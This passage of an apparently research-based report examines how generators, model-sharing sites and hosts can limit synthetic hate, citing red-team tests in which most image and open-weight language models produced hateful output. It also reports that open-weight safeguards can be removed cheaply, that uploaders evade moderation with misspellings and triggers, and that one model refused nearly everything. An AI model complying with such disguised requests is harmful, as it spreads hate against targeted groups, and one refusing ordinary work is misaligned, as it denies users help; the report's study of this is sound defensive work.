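3. What would it cost a blocked person to replace the provider? Levchenko and colleagues count the price of the new service and also the income lost while looking for it. For someone who posts hate, the costly thing to replace may be an audience. Where a free alternative is ready and waiting, people can move very fast. Zhang and Sastry report that when a Brazilian court had X blocked, more than 2.5 million users joined Bluesky within days. X had about 21 million users in Brazil, so even then most did not turn up on Bluesky at once.

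4. How many lawful users would it harm? A provider that can't see individual posts has to act on something bigger, such as an account, a website or a whole server, and everyone else who uses it suffers as well. Terra's other customers nearly did.

5. Is the provider willing to act, or does the law oblige it to? A company may have complete control over a layer and no wish to use it. In the United States that usually settles the matter. In the EU it doesn't if the content is illegal and someone has reported it.

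6. Who decides, and can anyone challenge the decision? Cohen (2021), a legal scholar, argues that when states make intermediaries block things, the intermediaries respond in ways that strengthen their own power. Zittrain suggested some safeguards: notify the publisher and allow an objection, review each block at regular intervals, and publish a list of what is blocked and on whose authority. He also saw the drawback of a public list, which is that it doubles as a directory of the forbidden material.

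These tests can conflict, because a measure that does less harm to lawful users may also be less accountable. Zhang and Sastry distinguish "hard" chokepoints, where someone deletes or blocks content, from "soft" ones, where someone slows it down or quietly shows it to fewer people. They rate the collateral damage of hard chokepoints as severe and of soft ones as moderate. But users find it difficult to notice a soft restriction, and they can't appeal against one they haven't noticed.

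### Estimating the effect

The first three tests can go into a simple formula:

reduction = share passing through × share caught × (1 − share that returns by another route)

The last term accounts for displacement. If everything a provider blocks comes back through another service, the term is zero, and so is the reduction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 hateful clips in a month, 800 with hosted generators and 200 with open-weight models at home. The companies behind the hosted generators tighten their filters and block 70% of the 800, or 560 clips. The makers of 40% of those, or 224 clips, get their clip anyway by rewording the request or switching to another tool. That leaves 336 fewer clips, which matches the formula's 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336.

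Meanwhile, model-sharing sites remove the add-on models behind 60 of the home-made clips (30%). People who run their own models are used to hunting for files, so the makers of 54 of these clips (90%) find a copy elsewhere and their clips come back. Only 6 disappear for good. Together, the two measures leave 658 of the 1,000 clips.

Better detection would hardly reduce the number of home-made clips. Even if the sites removed every relevant add-on, a 90% return rate would mean a net reduction of only 20 clips. Keeping people from coming back matters more. If the return rate for the hosted generators were 80% instead of 40%, the reduction would shrink from 336 clips to 112, even with equally good filters.

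The result also depends on the 80:20 split, which researchers are likely to get wrong because they recognise clips from commercial apps more easily. If the true split were 500 and 500, the same two measures would remove 210 and 15 clips, a total of 225 instead of 342.

The formula leaves out time, so a clip that returns after a month counts the same as one that returns within the hour, though for a video about yesterday's attack the delay may be most of the benefit. A clip that returns on a new account with no followers also counts as a full return. The share that returns can exceed 100%. If a ban makes a song famous and fans post more copies than the platform took down, the formula correctly gives a negative number, because the ban increased the number of copies.

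### The same formula for exposure

The example so far has been about supply, which moderators of a fediverse server can't control. They can, however, do a lot to limit how many clips their members see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that members of one server would view the 1,000 clips 10,000 times in a month, and that 85% of those views come from clips posted on a few badly run servers. The moderators defederate from those servers, but a tenth of the blocked views return when the posters open accounts elsewhere. Views of hateful clips then fall by 7,650, to 2,350.

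Blocking the servers cuts members' exposure by 76.5%, but it removes no clips, and people on other servers see as many as before. Members also lose contact with harmless users on the blocked servers, so the harm to lawful users has to count against the gain.

Cutting supply benefits everyone, but it is hard to predict by how much. A 34.2% cut in the number of clips reduces views by 34.2% only if the missing clips were as popular as the rest. If filters stopped mostly clips that hardly anyone would have watched, the effect on exposure would be small. Popularity can be very uneven, as it was in CyberWell's collection.

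### Why the effects of two layers don't add up

The generators' and sites' 34.2% cut can't be added to the moderators' 76.5%, because moderators can only block views of clips that still exist. Adding them would give 110.7%, which is more hate than there was to begin with. If the clips that disappeared were of average popularity, members would have seen the remaining ones 6,580 times. Blocking 76.5% of those views leaves about 1,546, a combined cut of about 85%.

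Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the two measures work independently. If filters and moderators detect the same things, such as slurs and swastikas, they will mostly stop the same clips, and both will miss the squirrel video. Another layer helps most when the people running it notice what others have missed, as members of a targeted group may with a coded insult.

Displacement also links the layers. If all 224 clips that came back after the generators' crackdown were made with open-weight models, there would be 424 home-made clips instead of 200. With the same effort, the sites' removals would then eliminate about 13 clips rather than 6.

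Two measures sometimes achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. If card issuers had blocked only one of the three banks in the spam study, that bank's customers could have moved to the other two, whereas blocking all three at once would have left them with weeks of paperwork. Similarly, if one company's hosted generator refuses a request that its rivals grant, the user can switch in a few minutes, so one company's strict filter may barely reduce the supply. The 40% return rate in the example is plausible only if most of the popular generators refuse the same requests.

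## What can model developers do about generators anyone can download?

A developer has the most influence over an open-weight model before anyone else has a copy. At that stage the developer can choose the training data, test the model and let outsiders try it as a hosted service. At release it can attach a licence and publish a version trained to refuse certain requests. After that, it can do almost nothing about the copies people have downloaded.

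### How often generators refuse

Hosted generators also rely on refusals, so researchers can compare them directly with downloadable ones. Chu and colleagues did this for images that attack people through animal characters. They collected 792 pictures from 4chan's /pol/ board in March 2026 and kept 35 that two reviewers independently judged to show a clearly hateful scene. They described each scene in words, replaced the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or the toy character Labubu, and sent the descriptions in English and Chinese, three times each, to eight image generators. They also asked generators to make the same swap in racist pictures from Wikimedia Commons.

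Across all the tests, 88.3% of the 14,250 requests produced a hateful image. The table shows the results for requests made from a written description alone.

| Generator | Developer | Type | Requests that gave a hateful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Alibaba | Open-weight | 99.3% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | Open-weight | 98.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Alibaba | Open-weight | 97.8% |
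| FLUX.2-dev-Turbo | Black Forest Labs | Open-weight | 94.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | Hosted only | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Hosted only | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Google | Hosted only | 97.2% |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | Hosted only | 66.6% |

ByteDance and Google could have inspected and refused all of these requests, yet their generators complied about as often as the ones anyone can download. Only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 stood out, returning no picture for a third of the requests, though some of those may have been technical failures rather than refusals. It returned a picture for 77.3% of the Chinese requests and 55.8% of the English ones. A user who got no picture from it could usually have gotten one from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, since at most 2.8% of the requests could have failed on both.

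These rates may be higher than for hateful requests in general, because the scenes are few and the reviewers chose them for being easy to recognise. Animal characters may also get past safeguards that would stop the same scene with people in it, but Chu and colleagues did not test this. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) used a language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts, then tested them on five open-weight image models with the external filters switched off. Only 46.0% of the hate-speech prompts produced an unsafe image, compared with 89.2% of the gore prompts. The difference from Chu and colleagues' results probably comes more from the prompts than the models, because much hate speech depends on words and is hard to draw.

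Open-weight and hosted models overlap for text as well. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, gave 17 open-weight language models ten prompts, ten times each. It ran the tests in September 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), and published the results that December. According to the ADL's *The Safety Divide*, no model refused a prompt built on the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy. A request for Holocaust-denial material got a harmful answer 14% of the time. When the researchers asked for the addresses of the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, 44% of the answers were harmful, although most of the addresses were wrong.

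The ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a "guardrail score" out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57. The ADL left OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b out of most of the results because it scored 99 by refusing nearly everything. The ADL also scored two hosted OpenAI models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4.

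GPT-5 scored low partly because of how the ADL measured harm. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would refuse, and the ADL found that GPT-5 often explained what was wrong with a stereotype. The scoring software looked for refusal phrases and for words such as "racist" and "kill", so it could mistake a rebuttal for an attack. People reviewed some answers, but the ADL calls the study exploratory and says some answers may be misclassified. JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) also noted that the prompts were long and contrived, so the results are weak evidence of how the models respond to plain requests.

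Most of the open-weight models in these tests still had whatever refusals their developers built in, although Giakoumoglou and colleagues included some that users had retrained to bypass content restrictions. Anyone who has the weights can remove refusals cheaply. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight language models they tested. Built-in refusals can therefore deter a casual user with an unmodified copy, but not a committed extremist.

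### Leaving things out of the training data

A developer can go further and try to keep a model from learning something in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Their software checked each training document against a list of technical terms, kept the more than 90% that contained too few of them to raise concern, and flagged the rest. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to drop. In a stricter version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total.

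The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team then trained language models from scratch on the filtered data and tried to teach them the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this teaching for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the team had added after training. They also did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question. A developer that has already trained its model would also have to start again, which is expensive.

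Filtering works here because the knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. Putting it back requires good teaching material, and the dataset and tests the team used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues also examined language models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, but these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove facts but not tendencies, since a model doesn't need specialised knowledge to be abusive.

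Hateful pictures raise the same problem. The squirrel video combines a squirrel, religious Jewish dress, a bank and a bag of money, all of which belong in an ordinary image collection. A developer could remove swastikas and Nazi caricatures from the training data, which would make the model less useful to people illustrating a history lesson. But a model that can draw each element of the squirrel scene can combine them on request. To prevent that through filtering, the developer would have to remove pictures of religious Jews, and the model would then be unable to depict the people the filter was meant to protect.

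Nudity is easier to filter because it is visible in the picture itself. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, compares three generations of the image model Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the first on lightly filtered web data in 2022. It removed adult content from the training data for the second, released that November, but appears to have included it again for the third, SDXL, released in July 2023.

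On the model-sharing site Civitai, searches for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, more than 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for the filtered second generation. Other changes to the model may explain part of the gap, but it is very large. Stability AI also lost some users over the filter. People complained that the second generation was bad at depicting celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity.

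Those users could go back to the first generation. The 128 results show that people hardly used the filtered model for sexual images, but not that people made fewer of these images overall. A filtered model reduces supply only if people prefer it to the unfiltered ones they already have.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has measured how well filtering removes an unwanted skill that is closely tied to a wanted one. Before releasing the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used to train the model further, but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these cuts. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi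 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the previous model, Kimi K3, a score of 33.3%.

Moonshot's filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Filtering earlier might have achieved more. The new model has the same base as Kimi K3, so the filtering affected only the later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even so, hacking relies mostly on general coding skill, and drawing hateful images probably relies even more on general drawing skill, so I would expect a comparable filter for hateful images to achieve less than Moonshot's did.

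### Testing and staged access

Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer can test it with the kinds of prompts that hateful users will write. After a separate study of video generators, the ADL urged companies to test for antisemitic and extremist stereotypes during development, according to Ynet News' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*. Such testing isn't expensive by the standards of AI development. Chu and colleagues spent a little over $2,000 on access to the generators they studied, although five people also had to label more than 13,000 pictures by hand.

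Users will change an open-weight model after downloading it, so testing only the release version isn't enough. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should also test how the model behaves after someone has deliberately trained it for a harmful purpose. They read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and found no mention of such a test. Only one report, on Nvidia's Cosmos, described testing for sexual content in any detail.

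A developer whose tests find a serious problem still has to choose between retraining the model, releasing it anyway and keeping it hosted. Staged access makes that choice easier by postponing it. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, fixes the problems that come up, and publishes the weights later. If a new hateful joke appears during this period, such as the one about what was promised 3,000 years ago, the developer can still train the model to recognise it.

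None of the ten video developers reported doing this. Running a hosted service takes servers and staff, which Kamachee and colleagues concede is a heavier burden for small developers and academics than for large companies. The hosted period may also reveal little about committed extremists, who have good reason to wait for the weights. And it has to be long enough for the developer to act on what it learns. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, and twelve days would hardly be enough to notice a pattern of misuse, retrain the model and test it again.

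### Licences and the copies already taken

Developers can easily prohibit misuse in a licence. Five of the ten video generators had licences that prohibited sexual images made without consent. Yet two of those five, Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, were among the four models that Kamachee and colleagues found people using disproportionately for sexual content.

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a separate filter for sexual images, but none of them did much to stop misuse. A ban on hateful use would be even harder to enforce, because people would argue over what counts as hateful. The ban could still matter to a business that builds an app on the model and doesn't want to be sued, and it would give a model-sharing site a reason to take down an altered version.

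After release, a developer can publish a warning, ask sites to remove altered versions, or stop supporting the model. It can also release a safer successor, but people will switch only if the new model is better at what they want. Problems in the training data can also persist after release. In December 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the large public image collection used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. The collection's maintainers published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the old one.

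### Do safer open-weight models make a difference?

Kamachee and colleagues think developers bear responsibility for what people do with their models. They argue that harm is foreseeable when a company trains a capable video generator on sexual material, adds few safeguards and publishes the weights. Most of the abuse comes from a handful of models, so the few companies that develop them could make it harder to produce.

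One more careful developer may still make a difference, even though dangerous models are already available. Kamachee and colleagues call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence from online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone determined to find a pirated film still could. Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so a small obstacle may stop them. Users also tend to stay with the first model that does what they want, because they build tools and habits around it.

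This applies only partly to hate. People who wanted sexual deepfakes turned to open-weight models because most hosted generators blocked nudity. Someone who wants a hateful cartoon has much less reason to do so when Google's generator will draw it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with hosted models and older tools. By that measure, a new open-weight image generator currently adds little to the supply of synthetic hate, since most of the material researchers could trace came from commercial apps.

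Hosted tools have also caused other kinds of mass harm. In January 2026, users of Grok's image editor made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to one researcher's count cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

The case for ignoring open-weight models has two weaknesses. One is that it is based on counts of images and leaves out what else a private copy allows. Its owner can produce thousands of images for a raid without any company noticing, use an add-on to adapt the model to a particular caricature, and continue after every commercial service has banned him. These advantages matter far more to a committed extremist than to someone making a joke.

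The comparison also depends on how lax hosted generators are, and that could change. If Google and ByteDance became much stricter than OpenAI is now, a downloadable model that complies 99% of the time would become the obvious alternative. Developers of open-weight models would then matter more, but millions of people might already have the files. For now, stricter refusals by the large hosted services would probably reduce synthetic hate more than anything open-weight developers could do. Those developers still have a reason to act early, because they can't fix a model after people download it.

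### What the law requires of developers

American law requires developers to do very little about hate. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. A similar law against hateful images would face First Amendment problems, since most hateful images are lawful.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers anywhere in the world who put a "general-purpose" AI model on the European market. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 include image and video generators if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.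 Developers of free, open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, and the other two do not address what the model can generate.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. The largest open-weight language models probably pass the threshold, but most image generators are much smaller and probably don't.

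Even for models above the threshold, the voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance doesn't single out hate. It lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A developer might add hate as a risk to fundamental rights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

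Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the law, with duties limited to the change they made. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, and the original isn't a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. A good home graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take more than ten years to reach that threshold. People usually make an add-on model for one caricature in a few hours.

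## Can the sites that share and run models act as gatekeepers?

The EU's rules for developers don't apply to someone who trains an add-on model at home to produce one antisemitic caricature, but other people can use the add-on only if they can find it. Many will look on a model-sharing site, whose staff can delete the file, hide it from search or close the uploader's account. Some sites also run models on their own machines for customers who don't want to download anything, as do companies that specialise in this. These hosts can see the prompts and the pictures, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

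*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces these sites back to the code-sharing services that programmers have used since the late 1990s. An early one, Algorithmia, started in Seattle in 2013 and charged customers a fee each time they ran a model from its collection. Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and became the most widely used site in the early 2020s. Civitai specialises in image generators. Uploaders normally give each model a page with a description, known as a model card, and often some sample pictures.

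### Why a model is harder to moderate than a post

Moderators can see what is in a post by opening it, but an image model's page shows them only the uploader's description and chosen samples. To learn more, they have to run the model and guess which prompts to try.

Gorwa and Veale add that models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training material, so a site may be storing illegal or copyrighted content that nobody would find by inspecting the file. A model also has many uses, and the site's staff don't see how people use it after downloading it. One hateful post may distress the people who see it, but a model connected to a posting program can keep writing new ones.

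Hugging Face's staff faced this problem in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher uploaded the language model GPT-4chan. The model, adapted from the open-weight GPT-J, had generated his bot's posts on 4chan's /pol/ board. Visitors could download it with one click or run it on Hugging Face's computers through a test page. A graduate student tried the test page four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

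Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the test page and one-click deployment. That would have put off casual visitors but left the file available to anyone able to run it. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers who build hate speech detectors might have had a use for this one.

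The staff didn't have to look for GPT-4chan because Kilcher, unlike most uploaders, had advertised it to tens of thousands of viewers on YouTube.

### How researchers found 23,947 models

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted the image generators that people openly offer for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. They searched eight sites, seven of which publish content rules. They combined those rules into ten categories of harmful use and took 99 search terms, such as "nudify", "weapon" and "suicide", from the rules' wording, about ten per category.

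Searching the sites for these terms returned 42,906 full models and add-ons. OpenAI's GPT-5 used their pages to identify the 28,948 that clearly made pictures from written prompts, then labeled any harmful uses those pages advertised. It assigned at least one harmful use to 23,947 models, about 95% of them add-ons.

Two people checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. About 88% of the harmful uses that GPT-5 assigned were correct, and it found about 94% of those the reviewers identified. Some of its mistakes came from disclaimers. For example, it filed one model under political misinformation because the model's page had a disclaimer against using it for political manipulation.

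| Prohibited or restricted use | Models (some count more than once) |
|---|---|
| Sexual content and nudity | about 18,100 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 |
| Violence, gore and horror | about 940 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 |
| Illegal activities and regulated goods | at most 60 |
| Spam and deception | 58 |
| Political misinformation | 20 |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | 18 |
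| Health and medical information | 4 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 |

Wang and colleagues' total counts each version and each copy of a model separately. It also includes a model if any of the seven sites restricted its use, even when the site hosting it did not. The largest group is 17,499 models for sexualised poses, which Civitai's rules don't restrict. But the total leaves out text and video generators, as well as models whose pages avoided the search terms. Wang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound.

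### Where deleted models go

Civitai held 10,678 of the models, and the much less familiar CivArchive held 8,318. CivArchive indexes models from elsewhere. Its founders set it up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other sites had removed. It publishes no content policy and no procedure for requesting a removal.

Wang and colleagues found that 9,760 models, or 40.76% of the total, were copies that a site had taken from another site. CivArchive, which consists entirely of such copies, accounts for 8,318 of them. On the other seven sites, only about 9% of the models were labeled as copies. Uploaders spread models too, and 8.74% of the pages linked to the same model on another site.

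The study found that Civitai had already deleted 997 of the models on CivArchive, or 11.99%. We can't tell from this how often deletion fails without knowing how many such models Civitai deleted in total. If it deleted 1,100, about nine in ten survived on CivArchive, but if it deleted 10,000, only one in ten did.

On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. The next day a large number of models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, making up nearly half of the study's models from that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. But CivArchive collects models from other sites, so the one-day jump could also mean that a few archivists copied everything they feared losing. Uploaders kept using Civitai, where the number of new models in the study's categories went from 451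 in April to 446 in May.

Archivists played a similar role with deepfakes. Civitai's crackdown was a serious setback for people who make sexual deepfakes, but they responded with a coordinated effort to save more than 5,000 models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

### Why only one hate model?

All seven sites with published rules prohibit or restrict hate, but Wang and colleagues found just one model offered for producing it. Either people who make hateful pictures rarely need a specialized model, or the search missed the models they use.

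There is good evidence that people rarely need a specialised add-on model to make hateful images. General-purpose image generators, both hosted and open-weight, already draw most of the hateful scenes that people request. An add-on is useful mainly when the general model does something badly, most obviously nudity, which developers have often filtered out. Even then, the gain can be modest. Wang and colleagues gave harmful prompts to 170 add-on models and the 18 general models they were built on, and had another AI model score the pictures for harm from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised use, the add-on models averaged 3.42, against 3.07 for the general ones.

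People can also make hateful content with an add-on that isn't hateful. The anti-Muslim pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli that circulated in India needed only the style. If a site's rules covered an add-on for that style at all, they would cover it under intellectual property.

But the search was also poorly suited to finding hate. Uploaders use the label "NSFW" (not safe for work) to attract people, while hardly anyone would advertise an add-on as "hate speech". Someone who had trained one on caricatures of Jews would more likely name it after a joke that the intended users recognise. Counts were also low for political misinformation and spam, which uploaders have little reason to advertise under those names either.

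Some uploaders already disguise their models. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names had altered spellings, such as "Su1cide". An add-on may also have a trigger, a word or phrase that calls up what it has learned. The trigger can be arbitrary, and one developer on the site Shakker used their own username for 74 mostly pornographic models. A moderator who tested such a model with obvious prompts might see nothing unusual.

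The accuracy checks can't settle the question, because the reviewers looked only at models that the search terms had already turned up. A random 500 of those would almost certainly have included no hate models. Some add-ons may also never be published. The researchers traced 668 models to one business that trains add-ons to order, with a price list covering 649 characters and styles and a record of 914 completed commissions. Its advertised work is mostly pornography and characters from existing works, but someone could pay a less scrupulous trainer for a caricature and would have no reason to publish it.

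Leaving out text generators also matters because the two specialised hate models researchers know about, GPT-4chan and the chatbot that 4chan users adapted from Meta's LLaMA, produce text.

Some hate may also be classified as sexual content. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examines Civitai and treats much of the site's sexual material as part of a pattern of hostility to women. The ten categories were divided into 17 finer labels, and GPT-5 gave 14,921 models more than one of these, but it used the label for hate only once. Whether it should have used that label more often depends on when degrading pictures of women count as hate, which the sites' rules don't make clear.

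Hate add-ons are probably uncommon on these sites, but more common than one in 23,947. If they were common, the search should have found a few dozen careless uploaders, as it did for criminal conduct. A better search would start from the add-ons that users recommend in 4chan's propaganda threads, or compare the sample pictures on model pages with known caricatures.

If special add-ons are uncommon, removing them can't cut the supply of hate by much. Suppose people make a fifth of hateful clips with open-weight models, and one in twenty of those clips depends on a special add-on. Even if every site deleted these add-ons and nobody found another copy, the supply would fall by 1%.

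### Sharing removals and closing archives

Wang and colleagues recommend that sites tell each other which models they have removed. A site would publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Another site could then find exact copies automatically, without anyone running the model or working out what it is for. The copies on CivArchive, SeaArt and TensorArt carry the name of the site they came from, so the operators of those sites could check whether the original was still up.

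A hash identifies only exact copies of a file. Training the model for one more step, or saving it in a different number format, produces a new hash. A committed extremist would therefore be able to evade hash matching, though it might still catch an archivist who copies thousands of files in bulk.

Gatekeeping also depends on sites being willing to cooperate, but CivArchive and SeaArt openly archive models that other sites have deleted. SeaArt at least has rules against hate, while CivArchive has no rules.

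A shared list would also spread mistakes, and people could abuse it. Four developers have pasted 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 of their models. They did it to deter theft, since the phrases make copies easy to trace and may get them removed from strictly moderated sites. If removal from one site led to removal from all the others, a rival's false report could do much more damage, and uploaders would need a way to appeal.

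Hugging Face could act against the archives more directly. CivArchive mostly links to files stored on other sites, and it advises people to preserve models by uploading them to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed the links from 2,099 of CivArchive's models to 3,820 files in 942 folders, which belonged to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. Four-fifths of the folders had no description. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to come across an unlabelled folder. Its staff could find these folders by following CivArchive's links.

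But a closed Hugging Face account can be replaced for free, much as web hosts were cheap to replace in the spam study. The 2,099 models are also only about a quarter of CivArchive's models in the study, so closing the accounts would leave most of the rest untouched. Deleting folders could also do a lot of harm to other users. Two of the folders hold an identical set of 9,982 files, of which the study identified 365 as offered for harmful uses. Deleting either folder would remove thousands of other files, and nobody has checked how many of those are harmless.

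Sites seem to achieve more when they check files as people upload them. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. That material is illegal nearly everywhere, and moderators can recognise what it depicts. An add-on for making hateful caricatures would be much harder to stop if it had a vague name and harmless sample pictures.

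### Companies that run models for others

An inference service runs models on its own computers and charges customers for the output. The customer sends a prompt, usually through another program, and gets a picture back. A company that runs an open-weight model this way has the same control over its own customers as the maker of a hosted generator.

Wang and colleagues checked the catalogues of two such companies and found 3,930 of the models from their study, all but two at Runware. Neither catalogue included the single hate model. The companies don't publish how often customers use each model, so it's unclear how much of their business these models account for.

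The researchers also tested five safety methods that such companies could use. They gave six of the harmful models the same 34 harmful prompts and recorded how often each method detected a problem. The filter that comes with Hugging Face's standard software for image models detected 17% of the 204 attempts. SteerDiff, a method that steers the model away from unsafe pictures, detected 96% and lowered the average harm score from 3.38 to 2.19.

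These results are promising for sexual and violent pictures but provide little evidence about hate, because only two of the 34 prompts concerned it and none of the six models was a hate model. A company that bought the best of these methods might still produce the picture of the squirrel stealing from the bank. The test also included no harmless prompts, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

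Inference services matter most to people who lack a good graphics card or the patience to set up a model. That probably describes many casual users and people who post hate for money, who could turn to these services if the big commercial apps became stricter. Filters at inference services would close off that route but do little about a committed extremist who runs models at home.

### California's rule for sites that host generators

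Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model-sharing sites fell between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI. AB 853, which became law in California on 13 October 2025, prohibits these sites from knowingly offering for download the code or weights of a generator that leaves out the disclosures the state requires. This duty begins on 1 January 2027, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), so it is not yet in force.

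The disclosure is a hidden, machine-readable mark required in pictures, videos and sound recordings, but not in text. It has to include the developer's name, the generator's version, when the content was made, and a unique identifier.

When AB 853 passed, California required disclosures only from developers whose generators had more than a million monthly users. A second law, SB 1000, removed that threshold when it took effect on 30 September 2026, but kept the duty on hosting sites (CalMatters, 2026). So from January, that duty will cover generators that are publicly accessible in California, whatever the size of the developer.

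It is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. Developers have to add the mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and it has to be extremely difficult to remove. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary written for programmers before the bill passed, points out that anyone with the weights can delete the step that adds the mark. It argues that either the feasibility clause excuses open-weight models or publishing them in California becomes illegal. It is also unclear whether an add-on counts as a generator, since it can't make a picture without a larger model. An inference service that offers no downloads seems to fall outside the rule for hosting sites.

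According to the commentary, sites won't assess models one by one. They may filter uploads, block visitors from California or make uploaders certify that their models comply. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation for developers and large platforms, but the clause setting this rule doesn't mention hosting sites.

Hugging Face joined GitHub, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing a draft of the legislation that required developers to revoke the licences of users who removed the disclosures. They objected because open-source licences are normally irrevocable. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the final version lets a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules notify the licensee instead of revoking the licence, and doesn't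 require developers to monitor what licensees do.

Legislators had harms other than hate in mind. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, discusses sexual deepfakes, scams and election disinformation. The mark could still help researchers who study synthetic hate, because it would show which generator made a picture, and they can seldom establish that now for open-weight models. But the law doesn't restrict what a picture shows, so a site could offer a generator built for antisemitic caricatures and still comply if every caricature carried the mark.

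## Does cutting off web hosting and network services stop hate sites?

A hateful picture, with or without California's hidden mark, can reach an audience only from a machine that other people can access. Someone has to rent out that machine and connect it to the internet. Companies have several times withdrawn these services from hate sites, and researchers have measured what happened next. Those sites hosted mostly text and ordinary images, but the cases show how a hostile community reacts when it loses hosting or network services.

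### What keeps a site online

A site's owner rents its domain name from a registrar. When someone types that name into a browser, the browser looks it up in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to find the server's numerical address. The browser's request then crosses several networks to the server, which usually stands in a web host's data centre and holds the site's posts, pictures and software. The host buys its connection to the rest of the internet, called transit, from larger networks. The largest, about 15 of them, are called "Tier-1" networks.

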